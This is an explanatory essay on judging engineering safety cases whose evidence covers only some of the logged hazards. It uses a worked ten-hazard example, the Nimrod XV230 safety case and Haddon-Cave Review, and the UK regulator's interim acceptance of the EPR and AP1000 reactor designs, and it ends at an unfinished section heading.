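# Judging safety arguments whose evidence covers only some of the identified hazards

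## Safety cases, hazard logs and the claim about the whole system

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes it, and a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor reviews it. The practice grew out of industrial disasters in Britain. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Engineers now write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and AI companies have begun to publish similar arguments for their most capable models.

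Some safety cases draw a conclusion about the whole system from evidence about only some of the hazards they list. A well-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, which was signed off with 40% of its hazards still open. Engineers disagree about how a reviewer should judge such an argument.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes early safety practice as backward-looking. Investigators studied accidents, and industries adopted rules to prevent similar ones. That works for building codes but less well for a new kind of system, which can fail in ways that no earlier accident has revealed. A safety case therefore adds an explicit rationale. It has a claim, evidence about the system's design and behaviour, and a structured argument that connects the two.

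Rushby notes that engineers cannot guarantee safety, because they would have to think of every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong, and they have finite resources to search a potentially infinite space. Each step of the argument can give strong reasons for its conclusion, but not a mathematical proof. In this field, "proved" and "unproved" mean shown, or not shown, to the standard that a careful reviewer expects.

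### Hazards, risk and the hazard log

A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm. In *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes a hazard from an accident, in which somebody gets hurt, and defines risk as a combination of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. On a train, a broken door sensor is a cause, a departure with the doors open is a hazard, and a passenger's fall onto the track is an accident. The ministry defines "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safe system may still have hazards and some risk.

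The UK Ministry of Defence requires its contractors to identify all hazards, from all credible causes, and to keep the status of each one visible throughout the contract. Contractors do this in a hazard log, a running record of every identified hazard and its controls, evidence and status. The ministry's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) lists the contents of an entry: the hazard, the severity of the accident it could cause, a target probability and a predicted one, the action engineers took to reduce the risk (or their reason for taking none), and a reference to the full analysis. Reports from the log must also separate controls already in place from those still being planned.

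An entry starts as open. Under the ministry's procedure, best practice is to leave it open until someone has confirmed that all the actions to reduce the risk are satisfactorily complete. This can take a long time. If the control is an operating procedure, for instance, nobody may write it until well after the hazard is logged. A hazard is closed once someone has shown that its control works and the responsible people have accepted that control. An open hazard may therefore already have a working control that nobody has yet shown to work.

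### From the list of hazards to the conclusion

The typical safety argument lists the hazards, shows that each is under control, and concludes that the system is acceptably safe. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, divide a safety case into a high-level argument and supporting evidence. The argument might be that two parallel control channels are enough if they fail independently. The evidence would be hardware reliability calculations and an analysis of failures that could affect both channels at once. This evidence means little without the argument, because only the argument explains why independence matters.

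Most of the work in a safety case is showing that each hazard is under control. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, give the example of a train door controller. They analyse the event of the train departing with its doors open, among others, using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. One such combination is the loss of both an optical encoder and the additional infrared sensors. Their remedy is more robust sensors, so the argument needs evidence that engineers identified the right requirement for those sensors, that the design implements it, and that somebody verified the result. All of this evidence covers only one combination of failures behind one hazard. Gleirscher and Carlan complain that real safety arguments tend to be too abstract, with a reference to a large package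 of analysis in place of this detail.

Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains it, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018) defines the elements:

- A goal is a claim.
- A strategy explains how a goal follows from the smaller goals beneath it.
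- A solution is a reference to an item of evidence.
- A context fixes the scope or meaning of a claim.
- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support.
- An undeveloped goal is a claim that the author has stated but not yet argued for. A hollow diamond marks it on the diagram.

SCSC stresses that the notation only documents what an author asserts. Drawing the diagram does not make the argument true.

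### The ten-hazard example

Suppose that a system has ten hazards in its log, H1 to H10, and that each could cause one fatal accident. The limit for the whole system is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident per year. Evidence puts H1, H2, H3 and H4 at 1 in 100,000 a year each. H5 to H10 are open. The safety case says "the system is acceptably safe". In outline, and with an equal tenth of the limit for each hazard, the argument looks like this:

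- Goal G0: The system is acceptably safe (at most 1 in 10,000 a year).
  - Context: The hazard log, with entries H1 to H10.
  - Assumption: H1 to H10 are all the hazards there are.
  - Strategy: Argue over each hazard in the log.
    - Goal G1: H1 contributes at most 1 in 100,000 a year.
      - Solution: Analysis and test results for H1.
    - Goals G2 to G4: The same claim for H2, H3 and H4.
      - Solutions: Analysis and test results for each.
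    - Goals G5 to G10: The same claim for H5 to H10.
      - Undeveloped.

The shares do not have to be equal. An author could allow H1 more than a tenth of the limit and H2 less, as long as the ten shares add up to no more than 1 in 10,000.

### Unproved is not refuted

The strategy in the outline is a conjunction, meaning that G0 follows if goals G1 to G10 and the assumption are all true. Rushby makes the same point about safety cases in general, that for a claim to be true, all its supporting subclaims must be true. G0 therefore remains unproved, rather than partly proved, whether four of the ten goals are supported or nine.

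A second line of argument does not automatically make up for a gap in the first. The safety case for a fictional factory press in SCSC's standard has one argument that each operating hazard is under control (the operator's hands in the plunger, for example) and another that the press complies with the relevant regulations. In the notation, two strategies placed side by side under one goal like this are both necessary, so compliance with the regulations would not compensate for a missing argument about the plunger.

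None of this shows that the system is dangerous. For accidents this rare, the yearly chances simply add, to a very close approximation. Writing r1 to r10 for the yearly chance of a fatal accident from each hazard, the system meets its limit if

r1 + r2 + … + r10 ≤ 10 in 100,000.

The first four add up to 4 in 100,000, so the claim about the limit is true if H5 to H10 together add no more than 6 in 100,000. If each of those six is 1 in a million, the total is 4.6 in 100,000, less than half the limit. If H7 alone is 1 in 1,000, the total is more than ten times the limit. The evidence in the safety case is consistent with both totals.

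Because the limit applies to the sum, the system can meet it even if some of G5 to G10 are false. For example, H7 could exceed its tenth while H8 and H9 fall well below theirs. This particular argument, however, needs all six claims to be true to reach its conclusion. If G7 proved false, the author could still try to support G0 by dividing the limit differently, but that would take evidence about the other open hazards, which the author does not have.

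The ministry's standard has a separate term, counter-evidence, for evidence that could refute a safety claim, such as a result showing that the system fails a safety requirement. Engineers have counter-evidence if they test the control for H7 and it fails, but they have no evidence either way if nobody has run the test.

SCSC advises an author who cannot find evidence for a low-level claim to keep looking and, if the search fails, to reduce the claim to what the available evidence supports. The author then checks every higher claim that depended on it, and may need to weaken several of those too. For the ten-hazard system, this process could end in a top claim about H1 to H4 only. In the example, the top claim still refers to the system, although the evidence covers only those four hazards.

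### Three kinds of gap

H5 to H10 are identified hazards for which nobody has yet produced evidence. They are the easiest gap to find, because each has an open entry in the log and an undeveloped goal in the diagram. From here on, "partial argument" means an argument whose claim covers the whole system despite such a gap.

A different gap arises when engineers deliberately leave a hazard out of detailed analysis. This is called screening, and it can be legitimate under rules that set how unimportant a hazard must be to be left out. Under the ministry's procedure, project staff keep the hazard in the log but close its entry, marking it "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and recording their justification. They might do this with a flood hazard for equipment that will only operate in a desert. The reviewer can then judge whether the justification is good. The work on H5 to H10 is unfinished,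 so the reviewer has no such justification to examine.

Changing a hazard's label can move it from one gap to the other. If the author re-marks H5 as "not considered credible", the number of open hazards falls from six to five without any change to the system. Whether this improves the argument depends entirely on the justification for the new label.

Hazards that nobody identified have no entry in the log and no goal in the diagram. The argument accounts for them only through the assumption that the list is complete, and an assumption in Goal Structuring Notation is by definition unsupported. SCSC's own examples word this assumption in two ways, as "all hazards have been identified" and as "all credible hazards have been identified". The second is easier to defend, but it leaves open who decided what was credible. A reviewer cannot count unidentified hazards and can only ask how thorough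 the search was. The ministry requires a systematic method and requires contractors to consider human factors, unauthorised electronic interference and the undesired effects of a system that is working normally.

Even if evidence also covered H5 to H10, the safety case would still depend on the assumption that the system has no hazards beyond the ten identified.

### Residual risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

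Controls rarely remove a risk altogether. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. In Britain the usual test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which involves weighing the risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it.

The ministry, following guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three bands. If a risk is intolerable, the organisation must reduce it whatever the cost. If it is broadly acceptable, and no group or individual bears a relatively high risk, then following up-to-date codes, standards and good practice is enough. A risk between these two bands is tolerable only if it is ALARP, which means the organisation must follow good practice and keep adding measures until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly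 disproportionate to its benefit. The word "grossly" favours safety, because the organisation cannot refuse a measure just because it costs slightly more than it seems to be worth.

A system can therefore meet a numerical limit and still fail the test. If a £500 guard would halve the risk from H1, the organisation would almost certainly have to fit it, even with the total risk well below 1 in 10,000. If the same reduction cost £50 million, the organisation could probably decline. Under the ministry's rules, only the people formally accountable for a risk, not the contractor who writes the safety case, can decide that it is tolerable and ALARP.

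There is not yet a firm basis for a decision on H5 to H10. The ministry's contractors determine residual risk after the controls are in place, and its procedure treats any ALARP argument as provisional until the risk reduction work is complete. Equipment should not enter service, or trials that could expose people to a hazard, until someone has formally declared its risks ALARP. As an exception, the procedure allows the responsible people in a military setting to declare a risk ALARP, under strict guidelines, while some controls are still outstanding.

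### The reviewer's question

The reviewer of the ten-hazard safety case has four estimates that add up to 4 in 100,000, six open entries, and a statement that the system is acceptably safe. The total risk could be less than half the limit or many times the limit. The reviewer has to decide what the evidence for H1 to H4 supports saying about the whole system, and what, if anything, the author must still show about H5 to H10 to justify the statement.

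## The Nimrod safety case, signed off with 40% of its hazards open

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft derived from the De Havilland Comet airliner, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) flew it for about 40 years. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case, finished 18 months earlier, listed the fire hazard behind the accident as entry H73, but nobody had properly assessed that hazard.

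The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to examine the accident, the safety case and how the Ministry of Defence compiled safety cases in general. The executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), sets out what each organisation did and failed to do (reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

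### The fire

XV230 refuelled in the air from an RAF tanker and turned towards its operational area. Eleven minutes after the refuelling, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew reported warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, turned towards Kandahar, declared an emergency and began to descend. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards the pilot of a Harrier above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and which had no automatic fire suppression.

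Enemy presence cut short the work at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so an RAF Board of Inquiry had to rely on photographs and recovered recording equipment. It concluded that fuel had most probably escaped into the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment next to a fuel tank, and ignited on a duct carrying hot air. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. He concluded from new evidence that the fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling, and that a leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source.

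The danger had built up over three modifications. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a cooling system in about 1979, with its own hot ducting in the same bay, and a permanent air-to-air refuelling system in about 1989. An engineer who examined only one of these changes could easily have passed it. The hazard came from having fuel and heat in the same compartment, and finding it required re-examining the whole aircraft.

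### Four years of work

A safety case was the obvious opportunity to take that look. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for every military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's had already begun. That work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the aerospace company, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the aircraft in service, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

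By then the Nimrod had flown for 30 years, and the people involved widely assumed it was safe anyway. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* picks out Haddon-Cave's description of the work as "archaeological". The people preparing the safety case looked for old design documents that would demonstrate the aircraft's safety, when they should have been looking for gaps in it. They also worked without the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had any part in the safety case and that very few there knew it existed.

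BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, the fire hazard from the hot duct, carried both labels, so the two groups together cover less than 70% of the hazards. Many entries had only a vague recommendation that "further work" was required.

These percentages count hazards, so nobody could have worked out from them how dangerous the open hazards were. The missing classifications made this worse, since a hazard without a risk category could be trivial or catastrophic. H73, like H7 in the ten-hazard example, was a single open hazard that could take the total risk far past the limit.

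### Handover, sign-off and the rating of H73

BAE Systems handed over its work at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the task was properly complete, and that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. In his 2017 speech, he said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

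The project team, as customer, and QinetiQ, as adviser, had other ways to find out. Haddon-Cave criticised the project team for failing to read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and QinetiQ for signing off the work without having read any of them. This implies that a careful reader would have noticed the problem. QinetiQ's representative at the critical meeting was also inadequately briefed and asked no intelligent questions. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the result.

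*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes the pressures behind the project team's inattention. The defence logistics organisation had been ordered to cut its output costs by 20% over roughly five years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on the Nimrod. The project team's leader, George Baber, told Haddon-Cave that he had at times felt "abandoned" by his superiors. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the team's failures but did not excuse them, and he counted the pressures as a significant cause of the accident.

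The project team still had to decide how to treat the open entries, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave said the hazard plainly was not tolerable, and he called the basis for the classification "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". Evidence at the 2008 coroner's inquest suggests how this happened. According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Baber said that a meeting in August 2004 had graded the risk of an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that the grade should have been higher. Even the loss of an aircraft can look tolerable if it is judged unlikely enough. Baber also told the inquest, according to Army Technology, that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

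Little evidence supported the grade of "improbable". Haddon-Cave found that the people managing the fleet had not monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed past duct failures, both of which an engineer would want to know before estimating how often fuel might meet a hot duct. In November 2004, three months after the meeting, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was still unfinished, so this was a chance to revisit H73. Haddon-Cave called the rupture a missed "wake up call". Human Factors 101 adds that nobody considered its implications for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

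### What the gap caused, and what the errors caused

Haddon-Cave found two faults in BAE Systems' work. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open, including H73, and the work was "in any event" full of errors of fact, analysis and risk categorisation. The executive summary does not connect errors in the finished entries with this fire, but they show that finished entries in the log were not reliable either. If the same people had closed the remaining entries in the same way, some of those would probably have been wrong too.

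BAE Systems left H73 without a proper assessment, and the project team then assessed it badly. The missing analysis contributed to the accident because the team had to judge a catastrophic hazard without it. By XV230's last flight, H73 had a rating, so a reviewer who only counted unrated hazards would have passed over it. The rating had also removed the most visible reason to go back and do the analysis.

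It is unclear whether disclosure would have been enough. If BAE Systems had told the 2004 meetings how many hazards were still open, the project team might have refused to sign. It might equally have signed and given H73 the same rating it eventually did, when it knew about the entry. Haddon-Cave's conclusion does not settle this, because it concerns a competent safety case, which requires more than a complete one. He held that a safety case drawn up with proper skill, care and attention would have led engineers to identify the fire risks and deal with them, and that the accident would then not have happened.

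Even a conscientious assessment of H73 might have missed part of the danger. The evidence that pointed to overflow during refuelling emerged only after the Board of Inquiry, and an engineer in 2004 might have considered just leaking couplings. But some controls do not depend on knowing where the fuel comes from. Better protection around the duct would have helped against either source, and a fire suppression system in the bay might have too. Haddon-Cave singled out the lack of a suppression system in 2017, saying that the safety case had not addressed it despite the obvious risk of fuel so close to high temperatures.

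He has also said that the safety case "missed" the key dangers. But its authors had H73 in their log and did not follow it through, so the accident does not show that their list was too short, at least for the duct.

### Responses and disputes

BAE Systems accepted part of the criticism. In its reply, published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, the company acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal processes and procedures, took full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly. That admission does not cover Haddon-Cave's finding that staff deliberately withheld information from the customer.

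The Ministry of Defence responded on the day of publication by pointing to a new post, Defence Chief Airworthiness Engineer, meant to better assure the whole process from project teams to the front line. The Ministry set up a separate Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK military's manual on air system safety cases, describes hazard and risk management as the overwhelming focus of Haddon-Cave's recommendations. The manual bases the overall safety argument on hazard and risk management, compliance with safety regulation, and confidence in the processes that produce the evidence.

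Haddon-Cave also disagreed with the coroner, Andrew Walker, who had recommended in 2008 that the ministry ground the Nimrod fleet until its risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Walker said the fleet had never been airworthy and accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave replied that the recommendation was based on a misunderstanding of ALARP and that the accusation was unjustified. He thought the fundamental problems were structure, culture and procedure, not indifference.

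Haddon-Cave, the safety case's harshest critic, did not infer from its failure that the remaining Nimrods were too dangerous to fly. He would have issued an immediate interim report if he had found anything that affected the fleet's current airworthiness, and he never felt it necessary. But he could also point to the many measures taken since the accident, and the ministry had by then stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air. The ministry accepted in court papers in 2009 that XV230 itself had not been airworthy in 2006, so the claim at the top of its safety case was false as well as unproved.

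The most serious criticism of *The Nimrod Review* concerns when the ministry's airworthiness regime began to decline and who was to blame. The Review traces the decline to the 1998 defence review. A campaigner's essay, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that the cause was a much older policy, developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988, and that Haddon-Cave had evidence of this but disregarded it without explanation. According to the essay, Baber should have inherited an up-to-date safety case from his predecessors. He had to commission one because no such work was under way, and by doing so he went further towards meeting his legal obligations than they had. If the essay is right, the Review was unfair to Baber and too lenient on earlier officials. The essay does not dispute that the entries were open, or that QinetiQ signed without reading the reports. Aerossurance, which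 is broadly favourable to the Review, makes the smaller complaint that it does not adequately justify including "business" principles among the parallels with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

### Four readings of the same case

Engineers with different views on partial safety arguments can all cite the Nimrod. Some hold that authors must close every identified hazard before they claim that a system is safe, and 40% of the Nimrod's hazards were open, including the fatal one. Others would concentrate the evidence where the risk is, and they can cite Haddon-Cave's complaint that safety cases give minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. A third group treats missing evidence as doubt that a reviewer should weigh. They can cite the advice of John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, which Haddon-Cave endorsed, that a safety case should argue that the risks are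 controlled and indicate where work is still needed. Still others want reviewers to search for ways a system could cause harm instead of checking an argument that it will not. They can cite Haddon-Cave's remark that safety cases tend to be self-fulfilling prophecies, and his proposal to rename them "risk cases".

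## The view that every identified hazard must be closed

On the strictest view of partial arguments, an author who has logged ten hazards may call the system acceptably safe only after closing all ten. If six are still open, the author must limit the claim to the four closed ones, however good the evidence for those four is.

### The argument for the rule

The rule requires a finished answer for every hazard, but not equal effort on each. A critic can accept that the claim about the whole system stays unproved while any hazard lacks support, and still find the rule too strict because some open hazards must be trivial. But nobody can tell which ones are trivial without looking into them. The statement that H7 is too small to matter is itself a claim about H7. It is a guess unless the author has evidence for it, and an author who has that evidence can use it to close H7, perhaps in a single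 paragraph.

An open entry also deserves more weight than an outsider's doubt, because the author's own team found a way the system could hurt somebody and considered it serious enough to write down.

Hazards are also easier to close before acceptance, when the author has a strong reason to finish the analysis and can still change the design fairly cheaply. Afterwards, the team moves on and every remedy disrupts a system in use. In his 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which Haddon-Cave recommends to anyone who writes safety cases, Tim Kelly called the usual result the "apologetic safety case". In such a case, the author admits that something does not quite work as intended and then explains why that is all right.

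The rule limits what an author may claim, but leaves open whether anyone may use the system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case. The duty holder, the person answerable for the risks of operating the system, then decides whether to use it. If a risk is still unacceptable after every practicable measure, the decision goes to a two-star officer or the civilian equivalent, and the parties must agree in writing when people may be exposed to the risk and why, for example because of military necessity. An army can therefore send out a vehicle with a serious unresolved hazard, but it has to record that it is taking a risk. This answers much of the worry that a strict rule would leave useful equipment idle.

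### What counts as closed

UK defence guidance comes close to the strict view. According to the Ministry of Defence, a safety case should document that "all identified risks are tolerable and As Low As Reasonably Practicable". For each hazard, project staff develop the sequence of events that could lead to an accident, evaluate the risk, agree on controls and give each control an owner. They then record the closure with a reference to the evidence. The owners can belong to different organisations. In the ministry's example, the main contractor might own a design change, a training authority a topic in the maintenance course, and the user an operating procedure. A hazard with all three controls stays open until all three are complete.

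The guidance is less strict at intermediate stages. If staff cannot yet reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, they list it as an uncompleted action and carry it into the next phase of the project.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines a military aircraft's safety case as a compelling argument that the aircraft is "safe for a given application" in a given environment. Its checklist for aircraft already in service covers the main remaining concerns and how they can be "borne within a both ALARP and Tolerable judgment". Closure in this sense means that a responsible person has examined the remaining concerns and accepted them.

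The international standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, works in a similar way. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, a guide for manufacturers, Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips (2022) explains that the manufacturer must be able to trace every identified hazard to its analysis, its controls and its residual risk. The purpose is to ensure that "all hazards are appropriately addressed and that every risk is adequately controlled". The manufacturer verifies that each control is in place and works. Before it knows the results, it also writes down what level of risk it will accept, which makes it harder to change that level to fit a disappointing test. All this work must be reviewed before the device goes on sale.

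UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, first appeared in 2020. It requires a safety case and gives long lists of topics for the author to consider. For many of these topics, the author must record a reason for leaving them out, so a topic the safety case doesn't mention does not count as closed.

Closing every hazard individually is still not enough to support a claim about the whole system. ISO 14971 has manufacturers evaluate the overall residual risk in a separate step, and the ten-hazard example shows why. Suppose the responsible people accept each of the ten hazards at 1.5 in 100,000 a year because each looks tolerable by itself. The log then has no open entries, but the total risk is 15 in 100,000 a year, 50% above the limit.

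### Kelly's trap: "The Approximation to the Truth"

A reviewer can apply the rule only if the open hazards are visible. In a 2008 article, Kelly described a common trap, "The Approximation to the Truth", in which authors hide open hazards, often without meaning to deceive. In the Military Aviation Authority's summary, the author draws a diagram claiming that "all identified Hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites the hazard log as evidence. But some entries in the log may be open, and some controls may exist only as plans.

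The outline of the ten-hazard argument in the first section avoids the trap, because goals G5 to G10 appear separately and carry the mark for "undeveloped". An author could replace all ten goals with one:

- Goal G0: The system is acceptably safe.
  - Goal G1: All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated.
    - Solution: Hazard log.

This version uses the same log as evidence, with the same six open entries, but it looks more finished than the original because it has no undeveloped goals and every claim ends in a piece of evidence. The Military Aviation Authority warns that such a diagram can also discourage people from thinking further about the hazards, since it makes the question look settled.

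An effective remedy is for the reviewer to compare the claim with the hazard log itself. This need not take long, because the UK Ministry of Defence's suggested layout for a log includes a summary of every hazard, its status and any outstanding action. The reviewer should also ask for the log's date, since logs change constantly and a diagram that cites "the hazard log" without identifying the issue may rest on entries that somebody has since reopened. This check catches only mismatches between the diagram and the log, not errors in the log's entries.

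### What a reviewer can do short of refusal

A reviewer who finds open hazards has options between full acceptance and rejection. Kelly and McDermid pointed out, according to Haddon-Cave, that organisations normally release systems with limitations.

The most direct limitation is a restriction on use. If H5 can only occur in the rain and H6 only at night, the reviewer can accept the system for use in dry daylight and leave both hazards open for other conditions. The restriction then acts as a control, so it needs its own evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence lists four questions about such caveats: how to inform the people who need to know, how to enforce compliance, whether the caveat adds new risks, and whether several caveats could interact badly. For example, a ban on night work might move all the work into hours when more people are near the machine.

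Alternatively, the reviewer can attach conditions, such as weekly inspections until the tests on H8 are complete. Somebody has to plan how to lift each condition, or it may stay in force after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

An expiry date makes the author come back with better evidence or lose the acceptance. It suits hazards whose evidence will take a known time to collect. But it doesn't protect people before that date, so it is weak as the only measure.

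Finally, the reviewer can accept the system provisionally and publish the list of open issues, so that readers can see what the acceptance doesn't cover. British nuclear regulators did this with two reactor designs in 2011.

### The EPR and AP1000 reactors

Britain's generic design assessment lets regulators examine a reactor design before anyone has permission to build it. EDF and AREVA submitted the EPR, and Westinghouse submitted the AP1000. Both assessments began in 2007 and had four steps of increasing detail. By the end of 2011 the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the safety regulator, was largely satisfied with the EPR and confident that the AP1000 could be built and operated safely, but it still had significant questions about both.

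On 14 December 2011 the Office for Nuclear Regulation issued interim acceptances for two reactor designs, the UK EPR and the AP1000. *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011) lists 31 numbered issues, and the AP1000 had 51 (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2017). The regulator said it did not intend to allow safety-related construction of an EPR's nuclear island, the part of the plant that includes the reactor, until EDF and AREVA had resolved all 31.

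Only some of these issues were hazards in the sense used here, such as internal flooding and dropped loads. Others concerned analysis methods, the overall layout of the control systems, or the lessons of the Fukushima accident earlier that year. Two concerned how claims in the safety case could be traced to evidence. The regulator considered all of them "significant, but resolvable", a phrase from its guidance that the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment of the Electricité de France* (2012) repeats.

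Each issue needed a resolution plan. To be credible, a plan had to include a list of documents, a timetable and the methods, and give persuasive reasons why the proposed work would be enough and would finish in time. The regulator sent plans back for amendment until it was satisfied. In mid-2011 it considered all the EPR plans credible but only 46 of the 51 AP1000 plans, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse pauses at end of UK reactor generic design approval process* (2011).

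For the EPR, staff then had to confirm five things in writing before an issue could close:

- EDF and AREVA had submitted everything they had agreed to provide.
- The regulator had reviewed it.
- EDF and AREVA had answered all the technical queries.
- They had identified all the relevant modifications.
- The response was adequate.

A separate panel challenged the staff's reasoning and made the final decision. Westinghouse's issues went through a similar process, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company* (2017) describes. The two projects moved at very different speeds:

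| | EPR | AP1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Interim acceptance | 14 December 2011 | 14 December 2011 |
| Open issues | 31 | 51 |
| First issue closed | 28 March 2012 | 14 October 2016 |
| Last issue closed | 7 December 2012 | 21 March 2017 |
| Final acceptance | 13 December 2012 | 24 March 2017 |
| Documents submitted to close the issues | about 450 | about 600 |
| Formal questions from the regulator | 165 | about 500 |

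Westinghouse stopped work on the assessment in 2011 and resumed in 2014, when the developer NuGen was planning to build three AP1000s in Cumbria. The rule works best in a case like this. The issues stayed on a public list, regulators withheld final acceptance, and nobody was exposed to an unresolved risk in the meantime because Britain had no AP1000.

To resolve their issues, EDF and AREVA improved the design in several areas as well as changing the documents. The Office for Nuclear Regulation counted 82 design changes over the whole EPR assessment. If the regulator had granted final acceptance in 2011 based on credible plans, the designers would have had less reason to make the last of those changes.

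When the Office for Nuclear Regulation gave the AP1000 design its final acceptance, it had recorded 708 "assessment findings" for a future operator to resolve. Most needed information that did not exist yet, such as the details of a particular site or the results of tests on finished equipment. The regulator therefore kept its conclusion narrow. It found the AP1000 suitable for construction on licensed British sites, subject to further permissions, and judged the design "capable of reducing risks ALARP" at that stage, but it expressly did not find the reactor ready to operate.

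The regulator closed every issue on its list, but it had first decided which matters belonged on the list and which could wait. For the EPR, it described the deferred matters as important to safety but not critical to the decision to start building. Anyone who applies the strict rule to a large project will probably have to sort open matters in the same way, which takes judgement that the rule does not supply.

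### Closure as a paper status

If acceptance depends on the number of open entries, people under pressure will find ways to reduce that number. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* warns against treating a safety case as a "paperwork exercise", which a closure rule can encourage. An engineer can close an entry by citing a control that does not work or does not exist. The Nimrod's safety case relied on a fire suppression system in a bay that had none, according to the Military Aviation Authority.

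Auditors can make the same mistake. Haddon-Cave quotes Major Holden, a former railway inspector, who complained to the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry that audits tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground. Three of the regulator's five tests for the EPR confirm only that documents arrived and that somebody reviewed them. The important one is the fifth, which depends on the competence of the people who apply it.

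Defenders of the rule can reply that this is a reason to make closure harder. Whoever closes an entry should not benefit from closing it, and reviewers should inspect the actual equipment for some of the closed entries. Closure should also be reversible. The UK Ministry of Defence wants people to keep trying to refute a safety case throughout the system's life, and to question the whole case if new evidence undermines an argument they had accepted.

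This is a good reply, but it concedes that a reviewer cannot tell from the status column alone whether a hazard is under control. Reviewers can rarely inspect every closed entry. Even the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which spent almost 6,000 working days on closing the AP1000's issues, examined only a sample of the submissions. The rule is therefore better at blocking a claim about the whole system than at supporting one. An open entry is a clear reason to withhold the claim, but how much a closed entry supports it depends on the quality of the work done to close it.

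### The penalty for a longer log

Suppose two teams build identical machines. One team searches carefully, logs ten hazards and closes four. The other searches for an afternoon, logs only H1 to H4 and closes them all. Under a naive version of the rule, only the careless team may claim that its machine is safe. Teams will soon learn to write shorter logs, or to split and merge entries until the count looks right.

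The Military Aviation Authority reports that the Health and Safety Executive has found safety cases whose writers had missed major hazards and so never studied them.

Supporters of the rule can reply that the careless team has not met the rule's purpose either, because its argument assumes that its list is complete and an afternoon's search is poor support for that assumption. A reviewer who has seen the longer log can ask the careless team about H5 to H10. Usually there is no second team to compare with, so the reviewer has to judge the search itself by asking who took part, what method they used and which past accidents they studied. The UK Ministry of Defence keeps closed entries in the log, which also helps because staff cannot quietly shorten a list after seeing how much work it involves.

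These measures reduce the penalty but don't remove it. An author who doesn't write a hazard down will have an easier time than one who does, unless the reviewer is good at spotting omissions. The closure rule is therefore unfair without a separate check on how the author found the hazards.

### Hazards that cannot close before operation

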